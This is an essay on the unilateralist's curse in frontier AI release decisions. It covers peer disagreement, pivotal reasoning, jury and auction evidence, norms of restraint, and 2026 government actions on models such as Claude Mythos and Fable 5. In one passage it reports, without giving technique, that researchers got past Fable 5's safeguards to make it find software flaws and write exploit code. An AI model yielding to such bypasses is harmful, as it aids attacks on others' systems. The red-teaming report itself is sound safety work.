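Philosophers have mostly argued about a harder case, in which two people have the same evidence and still disagree. They call someone your epistemic peer if that person is as well informed as you are on a question and as good at reasoning about it. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic each work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each friend should become much less confident and regard the two answers as about equally likely until they check.

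Adam Elga defends a similar position, often called the equal weight view. If you gave your own opinion extra weight just because it was yours, you would conclude after each disagreement that you had probably been right. After many disagreements, you would seem to have a strong record against your peer and would conclude that you were the better judge, although nobody had ever checked an answer. Elga finds this absurd, so he thinks you should give your peer's opinion the same weight as your own.

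Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view neglects the evidence itself. Suppose two labs read the same test report. One reasons well and concludes that release would be harmful, while the other makes a mistake and concludes that it would be safe. The equal weight view would require the first lab to move halfway toward the second lab's mistaken conclusion. Kelly accepts that a peer's disagreement is evidence, but he argues that it has to be weighed along with the original evidence, and that the person who judged that evidence correctly may be entitled to revise their view less.

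This dispute matters less when labs hold different data. A rival's judgment then reflects tests the lab hasn't seen, and Kelly can accept that the lab should take it into account. The dispute matters more when the labs have shared and thoroughly discussed all their evidence and the fifth lab still wants to release.

At that stage, Kelly's view gives the fifth lab little practical help. The lab may have read the evidence correctly, but it would feel just as sure if it had misread it. It knows that its estimate is the highest of the five, and the highest estimate is the one most likely to be too high. Christensen adds that a reason for discounting a peer has to come from outside the dispute. The fifth lab could fairly give less weight to a rival that had never tested its model for cyberattack skills, but not to a rival simply for reaching the wrong answer about this release. For decisions of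 this kind, Christensen and Elga seem to have the better advice, even if Kelly is right about what an ideally rational lab would believe.

### When a lab does not know what its peers think

A lab may have no idea what its rivals think, because it doesn't know which of them has a comparable model or has considered releasing one. Bidders in a sealed-bid auction face the same difficulty, so a rational bidder bids less than its best estimate of the object's value, a practice known as bid shading. According to Bostrom and colleagues, it bids what it would expect the object to be worth if it learned that it had won.

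The equivalent for a lab is pivotal reasoning, which means judging an act only by the cases in which one's own choice settles the outcome. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a lab's decision to release a system makes no difference if another lab will release a similar one anyway. The decision matters only if all the others hold back, so the lab should ask what the release would be worth if every other lab capable of it had considered it and decided against it. The reasoning reverses when a safety agreement needs every lab's signature. A lab's refusal then matters only if all the others would sign, so it should ask what it would think of the agreement in that case.

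To do this precisely, a lab starts with a prior, which is what it believed about the value of such steps before running any tests. It then sees its own estimate, x, and supposes that the other N − 1 labs all saw estimates below T, the threshold at which they would act. The probability it should give to each possible true value V is proportional to

prior(V) × f(x − V) × F(T − V)^(N − 1)

The term f(x − V) measures how likely an error that turns V into x is. The last term is the chance that all the other labs saw something below T if the true value is V. This chance is greater when V is low, so it lowers the lab's estimate, and the more labs there are, the more it does so. The lab should act if the average of the resulting distribution is above zero.

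Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for everyone to use if true values and errors both follow a normal curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A lone actor should act on any estimate above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four. The same calculation gives about 1.13 for five.

With two actors, the caution comes from two corrections. A lab that sees an estimate of 0.54 should first halve it to 0.27, because half of the variation in such estimates is error. If it then supposes that the other lab's estimate was below 0.54, the expected value of acting falls from 0.27 to zero.

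With five labs and a harmful step at V* = −1, a threshold of 1.13 cuts the chance that any lab acts from 58% to 8%. But it also makes the labs miss an equally good step about 5% of the time, up from almost never. A single lab deciding alone would make each mistake 16% of the time, so on these assumptions five silent labs that adjust properly do better than one lab.

To calculate the threshold, however, each lab must know how many labs can act, how the values of such steps are distributed, how large the labs' errors tend to be, whether those errors are independent, and that the other labs are using the same rule. Mistakes about these can be harmful. If all five labs thought they had only one rival each and used a threshold of 0.54, at least one of them would take the harmful step 27% of the time.

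A lab's assumption about the others' rule matters even more, and the lab can't work out how cautious to be without one. If the other four act on any estimate above zero, the lab's choice changes the outcome only when all four have negative estimates, so it would need an estimate of about 3.3 before acting. If the other four never act, it learns nothing from their restraint and should go back to a threshold of zero.

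Bostrom and colleagues conclude that this method will typically be infeasible, because people have limited computing power and seldom have a single number for the value of a real decision that they could compare and adjust. That seems right for the full calculation, since no lab knows the standard deviation of its own errors about the social value of a release. But a lab can ask, without any mathematics, whether it would still favour the release if all its competitors had examined it and said no. An honest answer would often be more cautious than the lab's first estimate.

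### Why acting on one's own evidence is not an equilibrium

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the LessWrong forum, takes pivotal reasoning further. It accepts the mathematics of the curse but points out that the mathematics describes people who act on their own evidence as though they were alone. Rational people with the same goals wouldn't do that, even if they knew nothing about each other's opinions.

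The post uses a simplified model in which the step is either good or bad, with even odds. Each actor gets a yes-or-no signal that is right with some fixed probability above one half. Everyone wants the same outcome, and in the basic version taking a harmful step is as bad as missing a good one. Suppose that five labs have 75% accurate signals, and each releases whenever its signal is favourable. If the step is harmful, the chance that all five signals are unfavourable is 0.75 to the fifth power, or 24%, so at least one lab releases 76% of the time.

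Suppose one lab has a favourable signal. Its decision matters only if the other four hold back, and under this rule they hold back only when their signals are unfavourable. The lab should therefore reason as if it had seen one favourable signal and four unfavourable ones, which puts the chance that the release is good at 1 in 28, so it should hold back. The labs would reach the same figure by exchanging opinions, but this lab has reached it without hearing from the others. Because a rational lab would abandon the rule when every other lab follows it, the rule is not an equilibrium in the game theory sense.

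Having every lab hold back regardless of its signal isn't an equilibrium either. If the other four would stay silent in any case, a lab learns nothing from their silence. A favourable signal is right 75% of the time, so a lab that sees one should release. But if all the labs reason this way, they all release on a favourable signal, as they did at the start.

The solution is a mixed strategy, in which each lab with a favourable signal releases with some probability between zero and one. At the right probability, such a lab expects to do equally well by releasing or holding back. For five labs with 75% accurate signals, that probability is 43%. Each lab then holds back 68% of the time if the release is good and 89% of the time if it is harmful. Four labs are therefore three times as likely to all hold back when the release is harmful as when it is good, which exactly cancels the three-to-one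 evidence from the fifth lab's own favourable signal.

If the labs follow this strategy, the chance of a harmful release falls from 76% to 43%, but the chance of missing a good one rises from almost zero to 14%. A majority vote would do far better, with only about a 10% chance of each error.

| How five labs decide | Harmful step taken (yes-or-no signals, 75% accurate) | Good step missed (same signals) | Harmful step taken (graded estimates, V* = −1) | Good step missed (graded estimates, V* = +1) |
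|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own evidence | 76% | 0.1% | 58% | 0.01% |
| Each follows the best shared rule, without talking | 43% | 14% | 8% | 5% |
| One lab decides for all | 25% | 25% | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 10% | 10% | 3% | 3% |

With yes-or-no signals, five rational but silent labs are wrong 29% of the time on average, which is more often than any one of them would be if it decided alone. With graded estimates, they easily do better than the lone lab. Part of the gap comes from the accuracy of the signals, since a graded estimate at V* = ±1 has the correct sign 84% of the time. But even if the yes-or-no signals were 84% accurate, the labs would take the harmful step 32% of the time under the mixed strategy.

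The rest of the gap comes from what a lab knows about its own evidence. A lab with a graded estimate can choose to act only when its evidence is strong, but a lab with a yes-or-no signal can't tell strong evidence from weak, so it can act less often only by choosing at random. Real labs are closer to the graded case, and nobody expects a board to decide on a release at random. But a lab that reduces its test results to "passed" or "failed" before its leaders decide loses the information that makes silent caution work well.

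The number of labs matters less than it does for the naive rule. With 15 labs, each should release on a favourable signal only about 15% of the time. The chance of a harmful release is then about 43%, compared with 99% if each lab acted on its own signal. As the number of labs grows, this chance approaches 42%. The limit depends on how accurate the signals are and on how bad a harmful release is compared with a missed good one. If labs wanted a release only when it was at least 70% likely to be good, five labs would make a harmful release 14% of the time, but they would miss 63% of good releases.

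The post's author suggests that Bostrom and colleagues may have been too generous in saying that the curse is lifted among rational agents. But they said this about agents who have all reached the same estimate, and it is true of those agents because they behave like a single actor. They claimed only that agents who can't communicate could manage the curse. The two accounts are mostly compatible, and both recommend the same kind of adjustment. The post's author also notes that the game has several equilibria. In one, a single lab acts on its own evidence and the rest always hold back, but labs that can't communicate have no way to settle which lab should act.

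The argument comes from research on juries. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) argues that requiring a unanimous vote to convict may not protect the innocent as people often assume, because a juror's vote only matters when all the others have voted to convict. Suppose each of 12 jurors has evidence that is 75% accurate, and one of them privately thinks the defendant is innocent. If the others vote honestly, this juror's vote only matters when all 11 of them think the defendant is guilty. In that case the odds of guilt are about 59,000 to 1, so the juror should vote to convict.

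In equilibrium, such jurors sometimes vote against their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that a unanimity rule may then make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person. The labs' problem has the same structure, because they avoid a release only if every lab holds back, just as a jury convicts only if every juror votes to convict.

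Jurors talk to each other, though, and when they can't agree the court may hold a new trial. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds each of these features separately to the earlier models. It identifies general conditions under which jurors do best by voting honestly and unanimity outperforms every other voting rule. The point about talking applies to labs too, since even a limited exchange of opinions may make it unnecessary to guess what others think. The point about new trials doesn't, because a divided jury leaves the case undecided, while a lab that favours release can go ahead even if other labs disagree.

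### Whether people and firms reason this way

The forum post cites evidence that people already behave quite rationally in such situations. If so, the curse would be a smaller problem than the basic model implies, because labs would correct for it without being asked.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli and colleagues, 2000) reports a laboratory test of the jury theory. Participants in groups of three or six each received some private information, then voted under a rule that required either a majority or unanimity for the equivalent of a conviction. Some groups could talk before voting. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of people voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted, so people do seem able to consider when their vote would matter.

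The groups' results matched the theory less well. Feddersen and Pesendorfer had warned that unanimity could lead to more false convictions, but these groups made fewer under unanimity than under majority rule. When the groups did not talk beforehand, the researchers could explain both the individual and the group results with a model in which people tend to make the better choice but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction, just as one lab's mistaken decision to release causes a release. So even if most labs reason well about pivotal cases, an occasional error by any of them makes the harm that the curse predicts more likely.

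The evidence from firms again comes from oil leases. In *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) studied leases off Texas and Louisiana that the US government sold between 1954 and 1970, in areas where nobody had yet drilled. Companies could survey the seabed but not drill before bidding, and they often drew very different conclusions from the surveys. So each had a rough estimate of about the same quality, as the labs do in Bostrom and colleagues' model. The researchers had production records up to 1991, so they could compare the bids with what the tracts turned out to be worth.

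The test covered the 12 firms and consortia that bid most often, who together made about 80% of all bids. These firms bid less than they could expect a tract to be worth, and they were more careful where more than six of them were potential bidders. On those tracts, the bids fitted the theory of rational bidding. The data did not fit a model in which firms ignored what winning would reveal about their own estimates. The average winning bid was $6.2 million and the average tract earned $10.5 million after costs and royalties, both in 1982 dollars. The profit may be somewhat overstated, because oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s and firms may have produced more as a result.

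This is more favorable to the oil companies than the studies Thaler reviewed. But it assumes that a tract was worth about the same to every firm. Some economists had argued that firms valued tracts differently for reasons of their own, in which case cautious bidding would not show that firms understood the winner's curse. A later study, *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry in US Offshore Oil Lease Auctions*, supports the assumption, finding that a shared value was an important feature of these sales.

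But Hendricks and colleagues also found that firms overbid on tracts with six or fewer potential bidders because they overestimated the tracts' value. That finding gives little reassurance to a lab with only a few rivals.

The oil companies also had advantages that AI labs lack. Many of them made hundreds of bids. They employed scouts to watch which competitors were surveying an area, and they typically drilled about three-quarters of the tracts, which showed them whether those tracts held oil. The students and construction managers in the earlier experiments had much less experience, and most of them overbid. A frontier lab makes a few major release decisions a year and may never find out how much harm one of them caused. The lab would probably not learn the right adjustment from experience, and would have to adopt it deliberately.

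### What a lab could take as its peers' views

A lab that wants to defer to its peers needs some record of what they think, which several kinds of public document could provide. In a system card, a developer describes how it tested a model, what it found and what safeguards it added. Risk reports cover more broadly the dangers a company sees in its systems. Many labs also publish safety policies with thresholds, the capability levels at which they promise stronger safeguards or a halt.

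The law increasingly requires some of this. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to disclose the capabilities of frontier models. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document them. None of these laws requires a lab to consider its competitors' disclosures.

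A lab can use a rival's test results directly, for example by running the same tests on its own model. A rival's decision to hold back reveals much less, only that its estimate fell below its threshold. The strength of this evidence depends on how high the threshold was. Suppose signals are 75% accurate. If the rival would have released on any favourable signal, its restraint is three-to-one evidence against release. If it was already following the cautious mixed strategy for five labs, its restraint is only about 1.3-to-one evidence, because it would often have held back anyway. A rival can make its decisions easier to interpret by publishing its threshold, but publishing its estimate before adjusting for the curse is more useful.

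Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public is a good test case because the company explained it at length. According to the University of Maryland, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model on 7 April. Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit flaws that software developers had not yet discovered. Just Security says it could reportedly do this in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, the company committed $100 million to help its selected partners, which run critical infrastructure, strengthen their defences.

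Just Security's writers were relieved by the decision but alarmed that it depended on one company's goodwill. They asked what would happen if the next lab with such a model looked at the same capabilities and decided that broad, rapid deployment was right. That lab would be like the optimist in the five-lab example, but with the advantage of already knowing that a well-informed competitor had faced much the same choice and decided against such a deployment.

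Suppose a rival's own tests made it 75% confident in a broad release. If it thought Anthropic's judgment was as reliable as its own, its confidence should drop to 50%. If it thought Anthropic was right only 60% of the time on such questions, perhaps because restricting a model can also suit a company's business, it should drop to about 67%. If it thought Anthropic was right 90% of the time, it should drop to 25%. Even a sceptical rival should therefore become a little less confident, unless it thinks Anthropic's choice had nothing to do with the danger.

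The rival would also have to check that it was facing the same question. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, so its verdict applied to a broad release in April. A year later, if defenders had fixed most of the flaws, a similar model might do less damage. Anthropic's verdict on broad release also doesn't settle whether limited access is safe. Within weeks of the announcement, there were reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, so a lab planning its own restricted release has reason to expect leaks.

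Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a rival has revised its estimate in this way. OpenAI's plan for Astra in September, with its initial limits on cybersecurity work, resembled Anthropic's approach. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic's judgment, or it may have found similar skills in its own model and reached a similar conclusion by itself. Outsiders would need to know what OpenAI thought before and after April to tell which happened, and a system card normally records only a lab's final view.

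If several labs hold back only because Anthropic did, their judgments are not independent, and a newcomer who counts them separately will give one company's evidence several times the weight it deserves. A lab could guard against this by writing down its own estimate before reading its competitors' reports, then publishing both that estimate and the corrected one.

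## Restraint as a moral norm

Suppose the five labs have shared what they can, and each has adjusted its estimate for what the others think, but the fifth lab still believes that releasing its model would do more good than harm. Under a norm of restraint, it can keep that belief, but a shared rule or a group verdict decides whether it releases the model. Bostrom and colleagues propose this for cases where actors can't avoid the curse by talking or by adjusting their beliefs. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". A cabinet minister follows the same principle when they argue against a policy in private, lose, and then carry it out.

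Restraint is easier than epistemic deference in one respect, because the lab doesn't have to work out how large its own errors tend to be or how its rivals reason. It can also keep saying that the rule gave the wrong answer. This helps the group, because the lab keeps its own estimate and can contribute it to the next discussion or vote.

The 2016 paper calls this approach moral deference, but philosophers usually use that term for adopting a moral belief because somebody else holds it, as when a person comes to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a trusted friend says so. Alison Hills and others have objected that such a person may believe something true without understanding why it is true. The objection doesn't apply to a norm of restraint, because a lab that follows one doesn't adopt anyone else's moral beliefs.

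### Why act against one's own judgment

A lab that holds back a release it thinks would do good is doing what it believes is worse for the world, so it needs a reason. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people with quite different moral theories could find one.

Rule consequentialists judge an act by whether it follows the right moral rules. In the version that Bostrom and colleagues cite, these are the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best expected consequences. They think this set would plausibly include a norm against acting alone, because the unilateralist's curse leads to premature and mistaken steps and most people can't do the calculation that would correct for it. On this view, a lab that breaks the norm acts wrongly even if its release turns out well.

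Others can treat the norm as a guide with no moral force of its own. They might accept only that an actor has moral reason to take a step if and only if the step would serve the common good. On that view, a lab that follows the norm will do what it has reason to do more often than a lab that always trusts its own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, on which someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by weighing those reasons yourself. For example, drivers have reason to avoid collisions, and they avoid more of them by obeying traffic lights than by judging each junction for themselves.

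The two views can give different answers when a lab has unusually strong evidence that it can't safely share. If the norm is only a guide, the lab may do better by trusting itself. If the norm is a moral rule, it still binds the lab unless it has an exception for such cases. J. J. C. Smart complained that rule consequentialism leads to "rule worship", because it makes people keep a rule even when breaking it would do more good. The unilateralist's curse suggests an answer to Smart. The lab only believes that breaking the rule would do more good, and such beliefs are often wrong when nobody else with the same choice shares them.

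But a lab that fully accepts that answer has a reason to lower its estimate, and doing so would be epistemic deference. The slogan seems to fit best when a lab accepts that its judgment is unreliable in such situations but can't tell how far wrong it is in this one.

Exceptions to the norm also need care. Brad Hooker's version of rule consequentialism, which Bostrom and colleagues cite, includes a rule to prevent disasters that can override other rules. A lab might appeal to this rule by arguing that a careless rival will cause a disaster unless the lab releases its own, safer model first. Almost any lab could make that argument, so a norm that accepted it would restrain very few releases.

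### One designated decider

Many different norms would lift the curse if everyone followed them. Bostrom and colleagues discuss four, and number the last three.

| Norm | What a lab should do | What labs need for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Designated decider | Act on its own estimate if it is the one chosen to decide, and otherwise hold back | To know which labs can act and which of them decides |
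| (1) Existing institutions | Obey existing laws and customs, if the curse would disappear if everyone did | An institution that covers every lab and a way to learn its rules |
| (2) Majority vote | Press for a vote among those able to act, obey the result and urge others to obey it | To identify each other, talk and count votes |
| (3) Imagined vote | Act only if it judges that such a vote would approve | No contact, but a good idea of what the others think |

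Their example of a designated decider is the tallest person able to take the step. That person takes it if they think its value is above zero, and everyone else holds back. This works because the tallest person is no more likely than anyone else to be the most optimistic. A group that follows the rule therefore makes mistakes only as often as a single person would.

But the tallest person may be biased or badly informed, and the rule gives nobody else a chance to correct them. Bostrom and colleagues also think people are very unlikely to accept such a rule.

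Labs would probably want a more sensible criterion than height, but such a criterion could bring the bias back. If the lab with the most capable model decided, it would tend to be one that had bet heavily on scaling, and it may well be more optimistic than its rivals. If the lab with the strictest safety policy decided, the group might miss too many good releases. Secrecy is also a problem, because two labs with unannounced models could each believe theirs was the most capable.

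A promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter somewhat resembles this norm. OpenAI said it would stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. One project would then make the scaling decisions for both. But OpenAI would judge whether a rival met these conditions, so it would still decide whether to stop competing.

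### Existing laws and customs

Labs could more easily accept a decider who already has authority. Norm (1) builds on institutions that people already support, which need not be legal ones. In the early 2000s, scientists published two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons. One described a mousepox virus that overcame inherited resistance to the disease, and the other how to make poliovirus from synthetic DNA. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for results that were especially easy to misuse, and to seek outside advice before publishing them. No law required this, but Bostrom and colleagues think the journals may have helped lift the curse by following the agreement.

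Few laws would stop a frontier lab from releasing a model, and fewer would stop it from training one. California's SB 53 requires disclosure but no permit. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the developer if it refuses. A developer must also notify the Commission when a model passes a set amount of training computation, but it does not have to wait for approval.

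In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it established the first federal review framework for frontier models. The review is voluntary, and companies may submit an unreleased model up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that under Section 3(c) nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". An analysis in Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a basis such as an existing statute to lawfully create a licensing system by order.

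### Two models held back by the US government

Ten days after the order, the administration used an existing power to restrict a model that was already on the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It had given Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government issued an export control directive on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of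 export control powers of this kind.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all the older and weaker models the company tested could produce the same demonstration. In its first statement, the company called the finding narrow and warned that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to every company, but it still obeyed the directive.

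Anthropic then trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure "alignment" with US interests.

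OpenAI's case came two weeks after the directive. OpenAI had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's capabilities. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners. The public launch followed in July, DW reported.

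OpenAI's own tests had not found the model dangerous enough to reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy. The company said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems.

Both companies held back a model that they thought fit for wider release, and both said so publicly. Their behaviour matches the slogan, but they had other reasons to hold back. Anthropic was under a legal order. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, note that OpenAI described its delay as voluntary. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it said it was cooperating because this was the "strongest path to broader availability". Neither case is good evidence that a lab would hold back out of concern about acting alone.

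### What it would take to defer to a government

If every American lab deferred to the same government, one decision would replace several, much as under the designated-decider norm. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that norm (1) can mean deferring to biased procedures or people. Critics of the June decisions have made similar complaints. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that a supposedly voluntary testing programme was really an involuntary approval system. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan noted that it had no published criteria or way to appeal.

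The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that Anthropic and the government had already clashed in public over military use of Anthropic's models. That raised the concern that officials could use safety powers to punish a company they found uncooperative. The report doesn't show that officials did this in June, but a lab that suspects it has less reason to treat a government decision as an honest judgment about the common good.

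Labs also find it hard to defer to an unclear rule. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which companies could use the latest models, but a White House official told the network that the administration did not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says the administration later completed the review framework required by the June order, and calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. But as of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models were covered, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

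Compliance is expensive too. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that labs earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after its broad release, before competitors catch up. A delay of a few weeks can therefore use up a good part of the most profitable period. A lab acting for the common good should still accept that cost if the delay prevents enough harm, but the cost makes labs less likely to hold back without an order.

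The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary alternative. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. None of these limits releases or training runs, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, it includes xAI. If auditors reported to every signatory in the same way, labs might develop a custom of waiting for the audit, much as the journals did with outside review.

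In a letter to California's governor on 15 October, Anthropic went further and proposed letting government officials ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk (CNA, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*). It opposed requiring developers to build a "kill switch" for entire models and preferred narrower measures, such as disabling one problematic agent. A bipartisan group of senators had been debating whether to let the federal government block unsafe releases, with companies able to challenge its decisions in court, but Congress had not moved the proposal forward by late October.

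A court process would fix several of the faults critics found in June. The lab would know who decides, could see the reasons and could appeal. It would also know that its competitors faced the same rule. But the government would still have to learn about the model before release, because a court can do little once people have downloaded the weights. Officials could reverse the Fable release only because Anthropic still controlled access to the model.

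### From labs to nations

Even with well-designed national laws, the curse can reappear between countries if labs defer to those laws, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. The country that thinks best of a step is the most likely to allow it. Deferring to governments would still help if there were fewer governments than labs. If five labs were based in two countries, and each government decided for its own labs, two judgments would replace five. On the assumptions used earlier, the chance of a harmful release at V* = −1 would fall from 58% to 29%, still above the 16% for a single decider.

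A country can also try to restrain another country's labs. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced computing power in overseas data centres. The Chinese developer Zhipu had planned to release its model GLM-5.5 in November, but The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that the rule could delay the launch to early 2027 or later, though the model was already late for other reasons. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the US government will consider requests for permission case by case.

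The clearest example of a law delaying frontier training runs is one that a government imposed on developers in rival countries. It isn't a norm of restraint, because neither company agreed to it and it applies whether or not a particular training run would do harm. Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

Restricting closed models at home has limits too. The Stimson Center cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models lag the best closed ones by only six to nine months. If he is right, holding back a model in one country may give defenders useful time but won't keep the capability from spreading for long. An international rule could do more, but few such rules exist for AI, and norm (1) can't help where there is no institution to obey.

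### Taking a vote

Under norm (2), labs would press for a majority vote among those able to take the step where no such procedure exists, obey the result and encourage others to do the same. With five labs, the outcome depends on the middle estimate, so a single lab's extreme optimism can't cause a release on its own. The vote also reduces shared bias as long as the labs' biases are at least partly independent.

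There is no public record of frontier labs voting on a release or a training run. The executives who endorsed Amodei's call to pace the frontier did not vote in this sense, because they didn't agree on an exact question or promise to abide by the result.

Biologists came closer in 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. They decided by consensus, and Bostrom and colleagues present voting as another way to do the same thing. The scientists had a planned meeting to wait for, and most did not depend on selling a product in the meantime. AI labs could copy the first condition more easily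 than the second, by agreeing in advance when a pause would end.

A majority vote can still go wrong because it counts how many labs favour a step but not how much good or harm each expects. Suppose three labs estimate the value of a release at +0.1, +0.2 and +0.3, while the other two estimate it at −3 and −4. The majority would approve, even though the average estimate is −1.28. If the two pessimists had found a serious danger that the others had missed, the group would ignore its best evidence. Labs should therefore share their evidence before voting, although a joint decision on a competitor's release would raise the antitrust problems discussed earlier.

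The options put to a vote also matter, since a release can be partial. If each lab has a favourite option and likes the others less the further they are from it, the middle lab's favourite would beat any alternative in a direct vote. A lab that wanted full release might then have to settle for access for selected partners, which it could probably accept more easily than a complete ban.

### Who should vote

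Bostrom and colleagues start with everyone able to take the step, partly because this group is often easy to identify. They then consider several reasons to change the group but don't settle the matter.

One reason to include more people is that this group may already lean towards action. Suppose ten equally competent organisations once considered building a powerful model. Six thought it too dangerous and never tried, and the other four built one. If three of the four now want to release, a vote among the four passes by three to one, but a vote among all ten fails by seven to three if the six still object. But not everyone without a frontier model declined to build one for safety reasons. Some lacked the money, and others might oppose building a model but support releasing one that already exists. The six should therefore vote on the release itself, after seeing the evidence.

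A second reason is that the step affects other people. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, two of three actors favour a step, but it would affect millions of people, almost all of whom think it would do net harm. It may be morally better to count their views as well. For a powerful AI model, that could mean counting almost everyone, and no lab can hold a worldwide vote before each release. A government could represent some of these people, an approach with the same strengths and weaknesses as norm (1). Bostrom and colleagues also suggest adding only people competent enough to evaluate the step, which would favour independent safety researchers over the general public.

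Some outsiders can't vote properly because the information they would need is dangerous. If a few scientists knew how to make HIV spread through the air, they couldn't let others judge whether to publish the method without revealing it to them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the scientists imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the method. Labs can often avoid this problem, because an evaluator can describe a model's abilities without publishing the prompts that unlock them.

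There is also a case for excluding some capable actors from the vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each alter the global climate through a geoengineering project. Four agree to obey a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. It seems unfair to let the fifth influence the others' decisions when it won't give up any of its own freedom, and excluding it might encourage countries to accept the rule. The same would apply to an AI lab that wanted to vote on its competitors' releases but reserved the right to ignore the result.

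That lab's evidence might still be valuable, so the others could consider it without counting the lab's vote. But they couldn't make the lab hold back. If the lab that refuses to be bound is also the most optimistic, the vote can't prevent the release it was meant to prevent.

### Imagining the vote

Under norm (3), labs don't need to meet. Each lab releases its model only if it judges that a majority of the labs able to release such a model would approve. If every lab predicts the others' views accurately, the result is the same as in a real vote. Bostrom and colleagues expect the norm to help somewhat even if labs overestimate how many others agree with them, provided the most optimistic labs realise that they are unusually optimistic.

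This condition is demanding. On the assumptions behind the earlier thresholds, a lab whose estimate is +1 should expect the true value to be about +0.5. It should therefore think each rival has about a 66% chance of also getting a positive estimate, and predict that most would approve. Any lab with a positive estimate would reason the same way, so the norm would change nothing on these assumptions.

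The norm helps only when a lab knows something about its peers' opinions. Labs can learn about these from published estimates and from public refusals, such as Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview. Pivotal reasoning does not need this information, because the lab supposes that every rival has said no.

A case from 2019 shows how someone might hold back from a step without changing his mind about it. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published only a small version at first because it worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading text on a large scale. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, set out to copy the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. In June he announced that he had trained his own version and planned to publish it on 1 July.

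Leahy then talked to people at OpenAI and to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Later that month he explained in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, why he would not publish after all. He wanted developers to have accepted norms of caution before a really dangerous model arrived, though he still did not see GPT-2 as a great danger. If someone immediately published a copy whenever a lab held something back, labs would learn that being careful was pointless.

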